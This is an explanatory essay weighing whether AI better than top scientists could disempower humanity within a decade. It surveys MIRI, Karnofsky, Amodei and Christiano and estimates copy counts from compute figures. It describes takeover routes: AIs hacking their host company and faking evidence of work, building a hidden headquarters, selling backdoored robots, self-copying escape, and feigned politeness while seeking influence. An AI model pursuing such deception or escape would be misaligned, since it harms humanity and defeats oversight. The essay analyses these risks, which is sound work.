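# Could AI systems disempower humanity within ten years of matching the best scientists?

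## What the claim says and what would make it true

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) runs on models. A model is a very large collection of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train a model with a program that feeds it huge quantities of text, images and practice problems and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers to improve the outputs. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute (processing power and the chips that supply it), but running the finished model takes far less. Because the model is a file, its owner can copy it and use the chips that trained it to run a great many copies at once, each on a different job.

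A model that answers a question and stops has no further effect until somebody acts on the answer, so developers also run models as agents. An AI agent uses tools such as a browser, a code editor or a robot to carry out a task over many steps. It checks the result of each step before taking the next, often without a person approving each one.

The claim is that if AI becomes better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, then within ten years AI systems will be able, individually or collectively, to disempower humanity, that is, to take control of the world away from people. The claim concerns only what AI could do. People who argue about the question often confuse that with what AI would want to do, but someone can accept the claim and still be confident that AI will never want to take control.

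### The chart and its threshold

The claim comes from a chart that Rob Bensinger, who led communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, circulated in December 2023. Bensinger was tired of online arguments in which people sorted each other into doomers and optimists, and wanted them to put numbers on specific statements instead. The futurist David Wood (2023), in *Transcendent questions on the future of AI*, welcomed the idea and went through ten of the chart's twelve questions. Readers pick a probability for each, from below 1% to above 99%, and also mark the range that they think a well-informed person could reasonably hold. Three of the statements belong together:

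- Within ten years of the threshold, AI systems will be able to disempower humanity.
- Within ten years of the threshold, AI systems will disempower humanity.
- The first AI to reach the threshold will disempower humanity within three months.

Anyone who believes the last claim should believe the other two, and anyone who believes the middle one should believe the first (setting aside a lucky success by a system that would usually fail). So a consistent reader's probabilities should never rise from one claim to the next. A reader who gives 90% to "able" and 10% to "will" puts the chance that AI uses the ability, if it has it, at 10/90, or one in nine. Wood calls the split between capability and "proclivity" inspired, and it does let two people discover that they agree about AI's strength and disagree only about its aims.

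Bensinger calls the threshold "STEM+ AI" and defines it as "AI that's better at STEM research than the best human scientists", whatever other skills it may have. STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics. "STEM-level AI" is a more readable name, but it could be confused with "STEM-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which Bensinger's essays from the same year use for something weaker. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) sets that weaker threshold at the basic mental machinery for human-level reasoning in all the hard sciences. A system could meet it and still be bad at physics because it had never studied the subject. Bensinger admits that "basic mental machinery" is vague and offers a substitute: AI that matches smart humans in one hard science, across all the scientific work that people do in it.

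The essay makes a stronger claim than the chart in other ways too. The "early" systems it warns about are those built in the five years after a developer correctly recognises that it can build such a system within a year, and the feared outcome is the death of every human being. But the essay's forecast about what early systems could do holds only if no breakthrough in alignment (the work of getting AI to have the goals its makers intend) or in global coordination comes first. The chart has no such condition, so a person marking a probability on it has to allow for futures in which governments clamp down in the second year.

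Because of these differences, the ten-year claim could easily be true even if the essay's forecast is wrong. Perhaps AI as good as an ordinary scientist is no threat to anybody for the first five years, but better systems might still be a threat if given ten years.

The claim is about whatever AI systems exist during the decade, including successors far stronger than the first to match the best scientists, however many copies are running and whatever jobs people have given them by then. Being good at science seems nowhere near enough to overpower a country, let alone the world. But the claim allows ten years for the other requirements to be met, so anyone who objects on this ground has to explain why they would not be.

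### Able, at what time, and how many of them

Here, AI systems are able to disempower humanity if an attempt would succeed. In this sense, a locksmith is able to get into most of the houses on her street even if she has no wish to, but a burglar who would have to get lucky with an open window is not. A looser reading would count AI as able as soon as an attempt had some real chance of working. Most people would find a one-in-ten chance of losing the world alarming, but accepting that there is such a chance falls well short of accepting the ten-year claim.

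Ability in this sense depends as much on the defenders as on the attacker, and on more than the attacker's intelligence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list five properties that affect whether an AI system could do grave harm: its capability, its autonomy (how far it can choose and carry out actions without approval), its access to tools and permissions, its persistence over time, and its competence at strategy. They also include the weakness of the safeguards around it. They warn that not every disaster would require all of these, since a system with almost no autonomy could still help a malicious person. An AI takeover, though, seems to require most of them. For example, a brilliant model that runs on a sealed computer and answers one question at a time cannot disempower anyone unless its situation changes.

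As one early reader of the chart pointed out, the claim's wording does not settle which moment in the ten years counts. Suppose AI systems could defeat humanity in year three but did not try, and by year six people had used AI's own discoveries to build defences that no AI could beat. The claim would be true if it means that an attempt would succeed at some moment in the decade, but false if it means that an attempt would succeed at the end of the decade. The end-of-decade reading is stricter, because any AI that meets it also meets the other. The looser reading is the natural choice for anyone worried about catastrophe, because disempowerment is by definition lasting, so a successful attempt in year three would make the defences of year six irrelevant. The stricter reading is of more interest to someone asking what sort of world people would live in afterwards.

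"Individually or collectively" widens the claim again, to include both a single system that could disempower humanity by itself and many systems that could do so only together. In the same essay, Bensinger expects that at least one early system will be strong enough by itself, and that if none is, several will coordinate.

"Collectively" could also cover many uncoordinated systems, each pursuing a modest goal of its own, that together might take over so many decisions and resources that people had little say left. It is doubtful that these systems would be *able* to disempower humanity in the sense above, since they share no purpose and are not attempting anything. But once the process was complete, they would hold the power anyway, which would settle whether they were able to take it.

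Official definitions of loss of control, a related idea, also differ in how many AI systems they refer to. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down "a model". The International AI Safety Report defines it as "one or more" systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Both definitions set a much lower bar than disempowerment, because a single rogue model that nobody could switch off would meet them even if human governments continued to function.

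### What people would lose

Disempowerment means that people lastingly lose the power to decide how the world is run, whether or not they survive. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls this loss disenfranchisement and distinguishes it from domination and incapacitation. AI systems would dominate people if they held illegitimate power over them. Power alone is not enough, since a good basketball coach has a lot of power over the players without disempowering them. AI systems would incapacitate people if they left them unable to get food and shelter, form friendships and otherwise build decent lives. A population with plenty to eat, pleasant work and no influence over where civilisation was heading would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

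Bales also describes a borderline case in which humans keep the Earth and AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would have no say in most of what civilisation was doing, yet could still have a perfectly good life on Earth. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether that counts as disempowerment. Nothing on that scale will happen within ten years, but a similar question arises if people keep their courts and elections while AI systems make nearly all the decisions that shape the economy. Reasonable observers may disagree about whether humanity would then be disempowered.

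An account of domination that Bales takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit complicates the distinction between "able" and "will". On this account, anyone able to control people dominates them, even without using that ability. Bales thinks it plausible that very capable AI systems in charge of armies and economies would dominate humanity in this sense. If so, the ten-year claim could come true and people would have lost something even if no AI ever used its power over them.

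Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish permanent disempowerment from human extinction and irreversible civilisational collapse. In extinction, no humans remain alive. In collapse, people may survive but permanently lack the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. In disempowerment, people may be numerous and even rich, but they have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of events and have no realistic way of getting it back. Evidence for one outcome is not necessarily evidence for another. A disaster that killed billions would still fall short of extinction, and anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what happens to the survivors, who live scattered across the globe and do not all depend on the same infrastructure.

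AI that could kill everyone could also, more or less by definition, disempower everyone. The reverse may not hold, because AI might be able to take control without being able to hunt down the last few villages. The ten-year claim is therefore easier to satisfy than any claim about extinction, and an argument that some humans would always survive would not refute it. The link between disempowerment and collapse is less clear, because AI that wrecked the world's power grids and factories might also disable itself, leaving nobody running the world.

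The word "lastingly" is hard to apply in a claim with a ten-year deadline because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, even a long failure to recover does not prove that recovery is impossible. They represent human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but they say the scale is uncalibrated and set no point on it at which people count as disempowered. Anyone judging the ten-year claim has to judge whether people could still recover, probably long before anyone could know.

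### One premise among several

By itself the ten-year claim predicts no catastrophe. It does its work inside a longer argument, of which Bensinger's essay gives an explicit version, here in paraphrase:

1. AI systems that understand their situation and do not value human survival will want to kill all humans if they can, because people are a possible threat and use resources that would serve almost any other goal.
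2. By default, AI systems will not value human survival.
3. Developers will scale early systems up to the point where they are able to kill all humans.
4. If it is very likely that no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination comes in time, then the first three premises make it very likely that early systems will kill all humans.
5. It is very likely that no such breakthrough will come in time.

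The ten-year claim is similar to the third premise but weaker. The first two premises cover motive and failed alignment. Unless something like the third premise is true, even a thoroughly hostile AI is only a nuisance that people can deal with. The argument also needs the first two premises, because without them it gives no reason to fear AI, however powerful.

Bensinger divides the third premise into three predictions: some developers will be able to build dangerously capable systems, many others will soon be able to as well, and some of those who can will do so. The last is a prediction about human choices. The ten-year claim includes an implicit prediction of the same kind, because AI systems will be able to disempower humanity only if somebody who can build them actually does.

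Bales examines a different step in the argument. He assumes for the sake of discussion that AI systems will seek and acquire a great deal of power, and asks whether humans would be disempowered as a result. He argues that this does not automatically follow, because one side can gain power without the other losing it. Power over someone does come at that person's expense, at least when it is illegitimate, but the power to do things need not. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and the patients gain too. AI is usually expected to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, which is a reason for it to seek the power to do things.

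Getting from there to human disempowerment takes further assumptions, and Bales spells out several. AI systems might want control over people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. For this to happen, the systems must be strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to have some use for them or fear them, and force must serve the systems better than trade. Alternatively, AI systems might simply take the resources that people need. They could do this even if they had no use for humans and no fear of them, but the threat becomes serious mainly if some systems have goals so large and open-ended that no amount of resources would satisfy them. Bales considers the existing arguments for the strongest of these assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled.

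Much of this concerns what AI would have reason to do, which the ten-year claim is not about, but part of the point still applies. AI that outdoes the best scientists would, almost by definition, have a great deal of power to do things. The claim also needs an argument that AI could turn this into power over people determined to resist.

Some writers hold that superior intelligence would be enough to disempower humanity, and others that large numbers of human-level systems would be enough. Among those who doubt the claim, some expect institutions and slow adoption to limit AI's power, while others think greater intelligence gives only a limited advantage. These writers disagree mostly about how fast AI would improve after matching the best scientists, whether it could keep running without the people who maintain its infrastructure, what resources it could acquire, whether many AI systems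 would act together, and how well people could fight back.

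## The view that superior intelligence would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. They and Bensinger think that AI much better than people at science would need very little else to take over the world. Such a system might start with no army, factories or money, but they expect that it could work out how to get them, or how to win without them. If they are right, AI could disempower humanity well within ten years of matching the best scientists.

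### High early capabilities

The third premise of Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is "high early capabilities". The most important of its three predictions is that some early developers will be able to build AI that understands its situation and could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody could stop it. Bensinger names some ways this prediction could fail: AI might never do science as well as people, no amount of intelligence may be enough to take over the world, or early systems might not be smart enough to use the ways that exist. The ten-year claim assumes that AI has already outdone the best scientists, which rules out the first. A sceptic who follows Bensinger's list therefore has to argue either that intelligence cannot be turned into control, or that ten more years would not make AI smart enough to do it.

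Bensinger's other two predictions are about developers. He expects many of them to be able to build dangerous systems within months or years of the first, because AI has spread that way before. Rival groups took less than ten years to match GPT-3 and ChatGPT, for example. He allows for two exceptions. Somebody might use an early system to stop everyone else from building one, which he calls a pivotal act, or governments might enforce a drastic worldwide ban. Otherwise, he thinks somebody will build a dangerous system, since plenty of people consider worries about alignment silly.

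The ten-year claim could come true even if only one developer, the most careful in the world, built a sufficiently strong system. But the more developers can build such a system, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back.

Bensinger does not think every system at his threshold would be this dangerous. A reader pointed out that human scientists also meet the threshold and asked why they cannot already carry out pivotal acts. Bensinger answered that the weakest AI systems at the threshold could not do so either. His prediction depends on developers moving quickly from those systems to far more powerful ones.

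### Thinking as the scarce resource

Bensinger admits that MIRI has never written a definitive case for expecting AI to be so powerful. One of the sources he offers instead is Soares's comments on a report by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined the argument that AI systems would seek power over people and cause an existential catastrophe, and put the chance of this by 2070 at about 5%. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, put it at 77% and suspected that even this was too low. He gave a 95% chance that AI systems with a dangerous drive for power would disempower humanity once people had deployed them, which is the step in the argument closest to the ten-year claim.

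His main reason is that the bottleneck on a decisive advantage is very likely deep, high-quality thinking. An AI with an internet connection can obtain money anonymously, hire people for physical jobs without meeting them, and pay for laboratory work. So if it could come up with a plan, it could buy much of what the plan required. People used to reply that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a powerful AI to the internet. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, thinks this reply is now so outdated that it doesn't deserve a serious answer.

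Soares also expects nature to hold powers that nobody has thought of yet. He describes the laws of physics as "full of exploitable hacks", and his examples include electric light in every home and the energy from splitting atoms. Somebody listing every way to destroy a city in 1800 would have left out the atomic bomb, and a list made today presumably has gaps too. But the bomb is weak support for the view that ideas are the only bottleneck, because physicists worked out the principle years before anyone had a weapon, and the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants to make the uranium and plutonium.

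Soares also argues that more thinking time cannot make up for a large gap in the quality of thought. He expects that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' time that he could not do with a million hours of six-year-olds' time. If AI were as far ahead of people as engineers are ahead of small children, humanity's eight billion brains would be little protection. The comparison does not show that AI would be that far ahead.

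Soares thinks new abilities could arrive suddenly for a similar reason, since a molecular machine whose design is 90% right would not do 90% of the job. Carlsmith doubted this, because the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and later ones improved gradually until one could cross the Atlantic. He found the example of the engineers and children more convincing, and thought a model ten times the size of the last one might plausibly think much better.

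A sudden jump would strengthen the ten-year claim, but the claim does not depend on one. Human engineers took sixteen years to get from the Wright brothers' first flight to the first non-stop Atlantic crossing. If AI only doubled that pace, similar progress would take eight years.

Carlsmith also asked which powers would actually do the job, and this seems to me the harder question for Soares.

When he tries to imagine how one AI could beat the rest of the world, he relies mostly on nanotechnology, biotechnology and nearly unlimited hacking. Without them, he finds it harder to imagine AI winning through persuasion, economic success or captured conventional weapons. Soares replied that unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown tricks of physics would easily be enough. Perhaps they would, but nobody has most of these abilities, and Soares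 did not say in his reply how much work it would take to get them.

### Why they expect AI to leave human scientists behind

In the 2023 MIRI essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger argues that AI will quickly surpass human scientists and keep improving. He sees no sign that human scientific ability is close to the limit of what is possible. Evolution never selected human brains for science, and they are strikingly bad at some of the basic operations it requires. Most people can barely multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, whereas a machine could in principle hold thousands of complex mathematical structures in working memory at once and detect connections between them. Engineers can also deliberately improve an AI's mathematical ability, and software gets better with more compute.

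Bensinger adds that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, could be enough to put AI well ahead of humans. AI would reach the human level and stay there for long only if none of these advantages were enough. He finds it implausible that progress would stop within such a narrow range.

His precedent is the board game Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest. But a Go program can play enormous numbers of practice games against itself and find out immediately who won. Some research is like this, especially in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the answer. A chemist, however, usually has to make a new material to find out whether it works. So Go is good evidence that AI progress need not stop at the human level, but weaker evidence about how fast AI would pass that level in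 laboratory science.

Bensinger uses the figure of five years to convey how little time he expects people to have, and does not derive it from a calculation. He thinks humanity will very likely destroy itself within five years of the invention of his weaker kind of system, and plausibly within three months or a year. With decades, people could try things, fail, learn and pass laws. Soares's timetable is also well under ten years. He thinks AI's help with AI research, which later sections take up, might decide whether the final stage lasts three months or three years, but he thinks the odds of survival depend much more on how well people have prepared.

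### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares made this case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the middle part of which tells a story of how AI might win. In the near future, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and gives it a large set of mathematics problems. Sable can reason in raw numerical vectors instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that this differs from current systems. Sable expands beyond what its makers intended, and an engineered disease that causes cancer spreads around the world in several waves. By the end, humanity is gone and a superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking) has pushed its technology close to the limits of physics.

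*Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that the story "isn't a prediction" and that the outcome is easier to foresee than the path. Each extra detail makes a particular story less likely, but the authors think nearly all the other stories end in the same place. They also tried to make this one slow and easy to follow. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that Galvanic could plausibly have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that the plot could then have skipped straight to superintelligence.

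Another page, *Why did you pick this setup?*, sketches a version without a breakthrough. AI gradually takes on more of the economy's work, people patch its faults as they appear, and things go mostly fine until, on an ordinary day, the systems become able to cut humanity out if they act together. This version fits the ten-year claim especially well, because the claim could come true that day without anybody noticing. But one story, or even several, cannot establish that nearly all paths lead to the same outcome. The authors accept this and say that the case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

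Reviewers disagreed about how well *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes its case. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the argument urgent but "not well developed". Asterisk's *More Was Possible* criticized the book for spending roughly its first two thirds retelling a story that Yudkowsky's circle had worked out mostly between 2005 and 2008. A friendlier *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong praised it as the best long explanation of why everyone would die, but would put "probably" before "dies". The philosopher William MacAskill, whose objections appear in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more optimistic than many about the risk of AI takeover but still wants to slow the explosion in AI's abilities.

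Alexander puts the chance of AI catastrophe below 25%, and guesses that MIRI puts it around 95% to 99%. He thinks it reasonable to object that several slow steps must come first: people have to build smarter-than-human AI, it has to spread through the economy, and it has to overcome humanity's head start. But he finds it hard to choose probabilities for these steps that leave less than a 5% to 10% chance of the full catastrophe within a decade.

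### The dispute over nanotechnology

Soares's main example of a decisive technology is nanotechnology, specifically machines about the size of molecules that can build things, including copies of themselves. An AI that had these machines would no longer need human factories, and a small number of them could multiply very quickly.

The best reason to think that such machines are possible is that living things are full of them. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are tiny solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day. Inside each cell, ribosomes assemble proteins by following genetic instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that engineers can do better than evolution, which has to work through small changes that are each useful at the time. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler explored designs for machines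 that would place atoms one by one to make parts from stiff materials such as diamond.

Biology shows that self-copying machines can exist, but not that anyone can build Drexler's kind within ten years. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal reviewed scientists' attempts in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build things from diamond atom by atom, and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly everyone in it worked on theory. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. Without good images, the team could not have told whether it had put an atom in the right place, so it moved to silicon, where it operated a tiny mechanical switch.

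The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s. titotal guesses that, at the current rate of research, Drexler's nanofactories are at least sixty years away, if they ever come. Moriarty also thinks Yudkowsky's scenario is a very long way off. Enthusiasts have been badly wrong about this before. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010.

However, one team's ten months of work is not much evidence about what a huge number of superhuman researchers could do. titotal's main estimate of how far AI could help looks only about a decade ahead and assumes that AI does not rapidly improve itself. But titotal expects experiments to be slow even for much more advanced AI. Good simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and people have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. Robots might do these jobs, but somebody would first have to build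 the automated laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the trip is only two and a half times as fast. Similarly, an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people would still have to wait for experimental results. But they argue it could need fewer of them. It could get more out of existing data, run many quick tests at once, or design a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

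They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because researchers kept finding better methods. It did most of its mapping in the last two years. This shows that better methods can speed up a project considerably, but the project still took thirteen years.

Some of titotal's worries don't apply to AI that meets the threshold. Bensinger told a reader that he wants his version to include the ability to run experiments and use physical tools, and AI that was hopeless at laboratory work could hardly count as better at research than the best scientists. But however skilled the AI was, it would still need someone or something to build the laboratory, and it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

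Yudkowsky and Soares say that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book's argument. The story of Sable does not assume it, and they think that a superintelligence would beat humanity even without a technology that let it win immediately. Several readers of titotal's essay made the same reply, and one of them was more worried about conventional biotechnology. Another reader objected that nanotechnology is essential to one version of the story, in which AI kills everybody with no warning and no visible preparation. Without it, AI would have to build or take over ordinary supply chains before it could do without people, which would be slower and easier to notice. This objection seems right. The ten-year claim could still be true without nanotechnology, but it would depend much more on what AI could do with ordinary factories, robots and human helpers.

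Few people have tried to work out how hard it would be for AI to develop nanotechnology. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research, but says that nobody knows whether enough brilliant AI workers could then produce nanotechnology within a few years. Epoch AI suggests estimating how long it would take a billion AI systems, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every mental task. If they could do it in a few years, smarter systems could too. Epoch AI could name only one public analysis of this general kind, which was about solar power.

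## The view that large numbers of human-level systems would be enough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, thinks AI could take over the world without being any smarter than people. He made the case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He thinks that enough AI systems with ordinary professional skills could overpower humanity if they worked together. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing all of us, rather than subtly manipulating us.

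This view avoids much of what Carlsmith found hard to imagine about a single brilliant AI beating the world. It doesn't depend on undiscovered tricks of physics or a mind that could talk anyone into anything, so people who doubt that extra intelligence is worth much can still worry about being outnumbered. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said he was happy to have every discussion of AI risk on the assumption that nothing will ever be more capable than a human.

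### From a workforce to an army

Karnofsky imagines an AI that has no body but can do more or less anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. As soon as training ends, its developer can use the chips that trained it to run an enormous workforce of copies. The copies do well-paid work such as software engineering or trading, and the money pays for more chips. Some copies look for ways to use each chip more efficiently, so that even more copies can run.

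AI systems would spread through the economy and might come to operate cars, robots and military drones. Humans would do most of this deployment willingly, because it is profitable. Karnofsky supposes, for the sake of argument, that the systems are hostile and able to coordinate. In his scenario they mostly behave well at this stage, and although a few are caught stealing or lying, people keep using AI.

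Up to this point humans could still win by shutting down or bombing the few places where most of the servers are. So the AI systems need somewhere safe, which Karnofsky calls a headquarters. They might recruit human allies with threats, lies or honest promises of good treatment after the takeover, and have them rent servers and buy property that would all belong to humans on paper. Or they might break into the computers of the company that runs them and fake evidence that they are hard at work, while using its servers for their own plans. If they already operated enough military equipment, they might defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government.

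AI systems with a headquarters could earn more money, build factories and develop weapons, including biological ones. They could also sell people robots with hidden back doors. Karnofsky thinks that humans might hesitate to attack the systems even after noticing something wrong, as they do with small countries that could do a lot of damage in return. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people often start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

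Running only a few copies might not reduce the danger. If human-level AI existed but people kept most of the world's chips for other purposes, a single escaped system could rent or hack into servers, copy itself and face little competition for computing power. Karnofsky thinks this situation is in many ways more dangerous than one with many copies running.

The early steps are easier to believe than the last. Companies already buy chips with the money they make from AI, and they would run more copies of a system that could do a professional's job. But Karnofsky lists ways to turn a workforce into military power without estimating how long any of them would take. An army also needs factories, fuel and raw materials, not just engineers. Later sections consider whether AI systems could get these things and keep production going without people. Karnofsky also assumes that the systems coordinate,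 which rival companies' systems might not do.

### How many copies?

Karnofsky took his numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute it would take to train and run AI of this kind. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the sum is:

copies running for a year = training operations ÷ (operations per second per copy × 31.5 million)

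The answer is about 320 million copies, which is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky imagined a system built around 2036, but estimates now exist for today's models. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, estimates that training a leading 2026 model takes 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. The model uses about 1.3 trillion of its parameters, the numbers set during training, each time it reads or writes a token, which is a word or part of a word. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that each of those parameters takes about two operations per token, and that a person thinks through roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 per second. A copy that thinks at human speed therefore needs about 2.2 × 10¹³ operations per second.

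| Figures used | Training operations | Operations per second per copy | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumptions | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| Nesov's estimate for 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 1.9 million |
| Nesov's projection for 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 9 million |

So the number of copies falls from the population of a large country to about the number of people who work for the world's largest employer, 2.1 million. This is because the training run is almost 800 times smaller than Karnofsky assumed, while each copy still needs about a fifth as much compute to run as he assumed. Larger training runs alone wouldn't raise the number of copies to his figure. Nesov projects that training compute will grow about 170-fold between 2026 and 2031, but the models will grow too, so each copy will need much more compute to run and the number of copies will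 rise less than fivefold.

The formula is also crude. Nesov assumes that training takes three months, but the developer keeps the chips afterwards. Over a full year, the chips could do four times as much work, enough for nearly 8 million copies. But chips waste more of their capacity when running a model than when training one. Nesov assumes that training uses 40% of their theoretical speed, while Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for running. Adjusting for both gives between one and six million copies.

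Epoch AI used a different method and got a similar answer. It estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. A person thinks through about 30,000 tokens an hour, so if an AI's tokens were worth as much as a person's, the models' output would equal the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. Taking both comparisons into account, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. These "workers" could do only the tasks that AI could already do. If each one needed as many operations per second as a human brain is often thought to perform, OpenAI's hardware would support only about 100,000.

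None of these numbers would worry military planners. A few million extra scientists, all better than the best humans, would be an extraordinary research force, but the world has about five billion people of working age. Karnofsky always treated the first population as a starting point, though, and on current figures the argument depends almost entirely on how fast it grows. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. At the slowest of those rates, the money that pays for two million copies today would pay for more than five billion within four years. Nobody knows whether costs would keep falling this fast for work at the level of the best scientists. But the ten-year claim allows for a much slower rate, and developers could also spend more.

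There is plenty of hardware to spend money on. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI.

It is less clear whether the copies could pay for their own expansion. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, where an engineer might charge $50 to $100. A developer with the only such system could make large profits at those prices. If several developers sold the same work, competition would push the price down towards the cost of the compute, and customers would get most of the benefit.

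### Another planet, and a country of geniuses

To show that bodies matter less than people assume, Karnofsky asks us to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can contact us only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about an equally large population of AI systems.

The comparison with another planet is a good answer to anyone who thinks that something without hands is harmless. People on the other planet could trade shares, break into computers, blackmail politicians and pay strangers to build things. But the comparison leaves out the AI systems' main weakness, which is that they run on machines in buildings that humans own and guard. We could bomb those buildings or cut off their electricity, which we couldn't do to another planet, so Karnofsky's argument depends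 on the headquarters. The comparison also understates the danger in one way, because people on another planet would have to start from outside, while AI systems might already be running our companies.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines that a "country of geniuses" appears around 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and it takes ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. He suggests that a national security adviser should describe it to the head of state as the most serious threat in a century, possibly ever. If the country chose to take over the world, by force or by influence, he thinks it would have "a fairly good shot".

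Amodei discusses the lack of bodies too, and calls it the best possible counterargument. He replies that the geniuses could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, and could design or build robots. He also doubts they would need to be physically present, since people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met.

Amodei's geniuses fit the ten-year claim better than Karnofsky's workers, because the claim starts with AI that beats the best scientists. They also combine numbers, speed and ability. But running copies faster leaves compute for fewer of them. The compute that runs two million copies at human speed would run only about 200,000 at ten times human speed. At Nesov's running cost, Amodei's full country would need roughly 90 times the compute that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had for running its models in 2025. If that compute doubled every year, OpenAI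 would have enough in six or seven years, even with no improvement in efficiency. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is more aggressive. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its compute.

Amodei agrees with Karnofsky and MIRI that AI could become dangerously strong, but he disagrees with MIRI that it is bound to seek power, or even that this is probable from first principles, because real models have turned out to be far stranger and more varied than the single-minded planners in the old arguments. He thinks our odds are good if we act carefully. On Bensinger's chart, he would presumably give a much higher number to "able" than to "will". Even his number for "able" might not be very high, since the claim requires more than a fairly good shot at winning.

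Amodei's and Karnofsky's views are not wholly independent. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, as he said in the 2023 interview.

In the same interview he said he had tried and failed to understand why MIRI is so sure that everyone would die after a takeover. The AI systems might need only a tiny share of their resources to leave humans with a nice life on Earth. So his argument supports the ten-year claim better than it supports any claim about extinction.

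### Losing control without a fight

People might also hand over power gradually, because each step benefits them. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, described this in an influential essay, *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise someone's wealth on paper than to give them more control over anything. In his scenario, as AI takes over more of the work, companies, police forces and governments get better at hitting targets that have less and less to do with what people want.

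For a while people notice problems with the targets and fix them. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for anyone to understand, and people have to leave the fixing to AI as well. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, since they really are getting richer. Some countries might slow down, but Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily.

In the second half of the essay, some AI systems have come to seek influence for its own sake. They stay useful and polite while that is the best way to gain it. Then a war or a cyberattack disables some automated systems, others fail or stop cooperating, and people can't recover. People might also lose control quietly, for example when a general gives an order and nobody carries it out.

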